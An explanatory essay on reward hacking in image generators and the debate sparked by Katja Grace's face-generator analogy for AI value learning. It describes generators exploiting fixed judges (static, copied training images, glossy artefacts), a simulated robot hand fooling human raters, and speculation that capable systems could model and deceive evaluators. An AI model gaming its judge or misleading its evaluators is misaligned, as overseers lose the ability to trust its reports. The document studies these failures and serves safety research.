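| Changes too small to see raise the score sharply | A flattened score | Broad biases, such as a preference for strong colour |
| Duplicated limbs or merged bodies | An additional judge for artefacts, such as ArtifactReward | Faults that this judge also misses |
| Nearly every picture has the same artificial style | A judge retrained against reference pictures | Any fault or style in the references themselves |

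Several of these faults may appear together, but combining remedies has its own difficulties. Hong and colleagues found that adding more judges only partly prevents reward hacking. Another group, He and colleagues, trained a generator on a weighted sum of lettering accuracy and two preference scores, and it learned lettering much more slowly. Also, any judge added to training can no longer serve as a held-out check.

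None of the remedies in the table prevents copying. Retraining the judge against reference pictures may encourage it, because a generator can raise its score by reproducing them. A developer who uses that method should search the generator's output for copies of both the reference pictures and the original training images.

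## The dispute over what image generators show about AI risk

Some writers on AI think systems more capable than people could take control of the future and use it for goals nobody wanted. One step in their argument is that human values are so intricate that a system that got them slightly wrong would produce a worthless world. Katja Grace disputed that step in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), citing generated faces as a counterexample.

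Grace was responding to a 2009 argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, who suggested that a powerful system with every human value except boredom might repeat one perfect moment forever. She replied that faces are fragile in the same way, since a face without a nose hardly looks like a face. A child drawing from memory may leave out the nose, but a network trained on photographs almost never does. She showed eight faces from the website thispersondoesnotexist.com without picking out the best ones, and admitted she had once seen a face made of neon green goo. She thought that if AI learned human values as well as it has learned faces, it might carry them out better than she does.

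Ben Garfinkel makes a similar point in an interview. He asks why systems that can recognise faces and fly helicopters should be unable to understand human preferences, according to the Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*. Neither Garfinkel nor Grace dismisses the risk, and Grace presents her points as gaps in the argument that somebody may be able to fill.

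The website's faces came from a GAN in the StyleGAN family. Research on GANs supports Grace's point about noses, but it also shows that learned systems can leave things out. Bau and colleagues' GAN trained on churches, for example, tended to omit people instead of distorting them. Each church could look complete, so the omission was visible only across thousands of pictures. A generator can also maximise a fixed judge's average score by producing a single image over and over, which closely resembles Yudkowsky's repeated moment.

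### The most face-like image

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied to Grace on Twitter, "wake me when the allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human". He meant that a system may have learned accurately what faces look like and still produce something else when asked for the most face-like image possible.

Commenters on Grace's post pointed out that the request has two meanings. It could mean the most typical face. A GAN's random inputs usually follow a bell curve, so the most probable input is all zeros, and a commenter who tried that input with a version of StyleGAN2 got an ordinary human face. This fits the results of Zhou and colleagues, who found that inputs close to the average gave cleaner faces that fooled people more often.

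Soares instead meant the image that a learned judge scores highest. His supporters predicted that this image would be monstrous but didn't test the prediction on faces. Nguyen and colleagues had run much the same experiment on other objects in 2014. Their searches produced static and repeated patterns that classifiers labelled with great confidence as digits or starfish.

However, the highest-scoring image is not always monstrous. In the dog-picture contest that Bai and colleagues describe, some contestants trained a generator against a frozen discriminator and got back the training photographs. These were realistic but not new, so they still did not meet the goal.

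One commenter used essays to explain why the highest score matters for AI risk. A person who wants an excellent essay wants the one that ranks highest by some standard of quality, not the most probable one, which for a language model may be one word repeated over and over. A system that chooses actions for their results also has to rank them, and it will take the one it ranks first. A face generator only has to produce typical faces, which doesn't test whether its knowledge of faces would remain accurate in a search for the highest-scoring face.

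### How small is a small error?

Grace used $d$ for the distance between the values a system learns and the values its developers intended. She expected more training data to shrink $d$, unless the system only pretended to share the intended values. Jenner and Treutlein (2022) reply in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments* that the gap could be larger than people commonly acknowledge.

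Ege Erdil, who works on AI forecasting, objected that a single number cannot describe such a distance. In a recorded conversation, Ronny Fernandez offered him one. Let $U$ be a person's values and $V$ the learned values, and let each pick its favourite among all possible worlds, $x_U$ and $x_V$. The distance is what the person loses when the learned values make the choice:

$$d=U(x_U)-U(x_V)$$

The value of $d$ can be large even when the learned values are very accurate on average. Suppose a judge's scores are within 0.01 of a person's on all but one of a million pictures. The best real picture deserves a 9 and gets about that. The remaining picture deserves a 0, but the judge gives it a 10. The average error is still only about 0.01, yet $d$ is 9, because the judge ranks a picture worth 0 above one worth 9.

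Erdil expected this $d$ to be very large even between two people. This is a problem for both his argument and Grace's. She had argued that people's values already differ, and that a future shaped by an AI with values inside the human range would be no worse than one shaped by another person. If $d$ is very large between ordinary people, then either a large $d$ is survivable or the danger isn't specific to AI.

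### Which methods sample and which maximise

Much of the disagreement was about diffusion models. A defender of Grace's analogy pointed out that these models don't maximise a face score. They learn to produce typical images, and guidance from a judge can then steer the output towards a request.

If $p(x)$ is the probability of image $x$ under the diffusion model and $p(c\mid x)$ is the judge's estimate that the image shows a face, guidance of strength $w$ aims for

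$$p_w(x)\propto p(x)\,p(c\mid x)^w$$

At $w=0$ the judge has no influence. At $w=1$ the formula is Bayes' rule, which gives typical pictures of faces. As $w$ grows, the samples concentrate on the images the judge scores highest. The formula has the same form as the optimum under a KL penalty, with $\log p(c\mid x)$ as the score and $w$ in place of $1/b$, so raising $w$ moves gradually from sampling to maximising the score.

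Suppose the judge is 90% sure about ordinary faces and 99.99% sure about a meaningless texture, which the diffusion model makes a million times less often. At $w=1$ the texture is still about a million times rarer. It catches up only at a strength of about 131, and at 200 it outnumbers the faces by about 1,400 to one. The texture gains so slowly because a probability can't exceed 1. The scores used in reward training often have no such ceiling. If the texture scored 8 and an ordinary face 1, it would catch up at a strength of about 2. (Real guidance works on half-finished, noisy images and only approximates the formula.)

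Both sides accepted that extreme guidance produces bizarre images, but they disagreed about whether this is relevant to systems people would build. The table sorts the methods by their goals.

| Method | What it aims for | What researchers saw |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion training on photographs | Typical images | Realistic pictures, with some copies of training images |
| GAN whose discriminator keeps learning | Typical images, by way of repeated small steps towards higher scores | Realistic pictures, often with partial mode collapse |
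| GAN with a frozen discriminator | The highest score | Immediate collapse in BigGAN |
| Reward training with a KL penalty | A compromise between the two | Better quality and variety than without the penalty, but slower learning |
| Reward training without a penalty | The highest average score | Early gains, then static or nearly identical pictures |
| Direct search for images that a classifier accepts | The highest score | Static and patterns with over 99% confidence |

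Another commenter rejected Soares's picture of how a system would use its concepts. He argued that someone looking for a partner does not search for whatever would most strongly match their idea of a good relationship, so an AI with learned values need not search that way either. That may be true of a finished system. But a generator tuned with DDPO doesn't search for high scores when it makes a picture, and Black and colleagues still got noise, because the training procedure had already searched for them.

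### Whether anyone has to build a maximiser

The defender of diffusion models suggested that future AI could plan the way these models generate images. One network would propose realistic courses of action, and a judge would steer that network towards good outcomes. More computing power would then make the plans more realistic, not more extreme. If the judge had too much influence, the plan would be unrealistic and would simply fail. He saw more danger in a judge too weak for its generator, which he compared to asking for a picture of a happy person and getting a lifelike one of a corpse.

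He also asked why anyone would freeze the judge, since doing so would break a working system. Erdil answered that people avoid freezing it because they know it fails, and that this failure was his point.

Practice has changed since both remarks were made. From 2023 onwards, researchers regularly trained diffusion models to score highly with a frozen judge, using methods such as DDPO, DRaFT and DanceGRPO. They did so because typical pictures were not good enough, the same reason given in the essay example. Stopping the training in time often produced a real improvement, as with Clark and colleagues' raccoon washing dishes. Diffusion models still learn from photographs without maximising a score, but some of the later training does maximise one.

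The later results also complicate the idea that a failure would be harmless nonsense. Static fits that description, but the output of the larger Janus-Pro model trained on HPS does not, because its aesthetic rating rose while its realism fell.

A critic raised a different problem with relying on typical examples. Keeping a generator close to its training data does little harm with faces, because a good picture of a face is also a typical one. He predicted that it would be hard to use guidance to get decent faces from a diffusion model trained on everything except faces. Similarly, a planner that stays close to familiar plans may be unable to do anything very new. The defender answered that a planner could gradually move beyond familiar plans by continuing to train on simulated results of its own plans.

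In the GARDO experiments, a generator trained with a moving reference model produced ten objects on request far more often than the original did. But moving the reference weakens the protection against a flawed judge, so the defender's gradual approach would depend on the judge staying reliable throughout.

### Judges that look for exploits

His other suggestion was to keep retraining the judge alongside the generator. Amodei, Olah and colleagues had proposed a more ambitious version in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). They observed that a learning system looks for high reward, while the reward function is static and can't respond to attempts to game it. They proposed making the reward function an agent too, one that looks for situations the system rates highly but a person would rate poorly. They compared this arrangement to a GAN and added that the checking agent would have to be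 more powerful, in some sense, than the agent it checks.

A GAN's discriminator does only part of this job. It learns from the images the generator produces and doesn't search for worse ones. It is easy to retrain without human labels, because each image is already known to be real or generated. But it learns what is typical of the data, whereas the 2016 proposal concerns what people would approve of. Adv-GRPO has the same limitation, though it uses reference pictures instead of photographs.

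Nguyen and colleagues tried something closer to the proposal by retraining classifiers on images that had fooled them, but this helped only one of their two networks. Christiano and colleagues had more success with Pong, where people kept supplying new information about what they wanted. The difference matters for more capable systems because retraining can correct only the errors that a person or another system detects.

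### What the judge cannot see

Fernandez thought the most important weakness in Grace's analogy was that people are much worse at recognising whether a plan will lead to a good world than at recognising faces. They are nearly perfect at recognising faces, so they can catch a face generator's mistakes. But some plans may look excellent to every human judge, and to every network trained on those judgments, and still be terrible.

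Image generation has a version of this problem, because a picture doesn't contain everything that matters about it. Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work on learning from human comparisons, gave the example of an AI that is supposed to make original art. If it copies an existing work, a judge who sees only the picture cannot tell. Copying may be easy for the AI because it has the original, but to detect the copy, the judge would have to know every picture the AI might have used. Better taste wouldn't help the judge, because the picture doesn't show how the AI made it.

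Memorisation in image generators follows this pattern closely. A copied photograph looks as realistic as the original, so human raters and reward models are unlikely to score it lower. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Carlini and colleagues could identify copies from Stable Diffusion because they could search its training images. The organisers of the dog-picture contest had the training set but still had to read the contestants' code. Outsiders usually cannot see a commercial generator's code or training images.

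Given Christiano's example, Grace's faces show only that a network can learn properties visible in its examples. Originality is not visible in a picture, and a judge may not be able to see many of the things people care about in an action, such as its motive or later effects.

### Rare errors and more capable systems

Erdil's main concern was the harm a mistake could do. He guessed that a million faces from the website would include one or two that looked very unrealistic. This hardly matters with faces, and developers can learn from each failure when they build the next version. StyleGAN's history supports him, because Karras and colleagues removed the droplets only after noticing them in finished pictures. If a single mistake could be catastrophic, developers might not get a chance to correct it.

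Fernandez replied that he would be pretty happy with one failure in a million, since he had expected something closer to 70%. Erdil was not reassured, because many powerful systems would each make many decisions. A billion decisions at that rate would include about 1,000 failures.

How often a glitch appears also depends on how a system uses its judge. Suppose one picture in a million is a glitch that the judge scores above any normal picture. A system that makes one picture will show a glitch one time in a million, but a system that makes a million pictures and keeps the highest-scoring one will show a glitch about 63% of the time. Grace's eight faces illustrate good behaviour on typical outputs, which is therefore weak evidence about a system that searches widely before it acts.

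The same pattern appears in text generation. In 2020, OpenAI researchers trained a language model to write summaries that a fixed judge would score highly. People at first preferred the new summaries, but as training moved the model further from its original version, the judge's scores kept rising while people's preference for the summaries fell. A KL penalty helped with both text and images.

It is less clear whether more capable systems exploit their judges more. Some participants in these debates had heard anecdotally that they do. Hong and colleagues found similar artefacts in the one-billion- and seven-billion-parameter versions of Janus-Pro, but two sizes of one model are a narrow test.

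Some of Grace's critics thought her analogy missed the original worry. They said they had always expected a very capable AI to understand human values but doubted that it would act on them. Others replied that before deep learning, it was far from obvious that a machine could learn what humans value in time for that to be useful. An image judge can have information about realism that its ordinary score does not use. When Chen and colleagues added the word "realistic" to the prompt they gave HPS v2.1, its score for a glossy picture fell.

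The analogy is weakest for systems that understand their judges. Erdil worried that a capable AI might find it easier to predict what a human evaluator would approve of than to do a difficult task properly. In a 2017 experiment, a simulated robot hand learned to hover between the camera and a ball, which made it look to human raters as if it were holding the ball. Nobody thinks the hand intended to deceive them, since it found the position by trial and error, much as image generators find glossy colours. A system that could model its evaluators could work out such a position in advance. Image generators have no such model, so experiments on them can't show how often that system would choose to do this.
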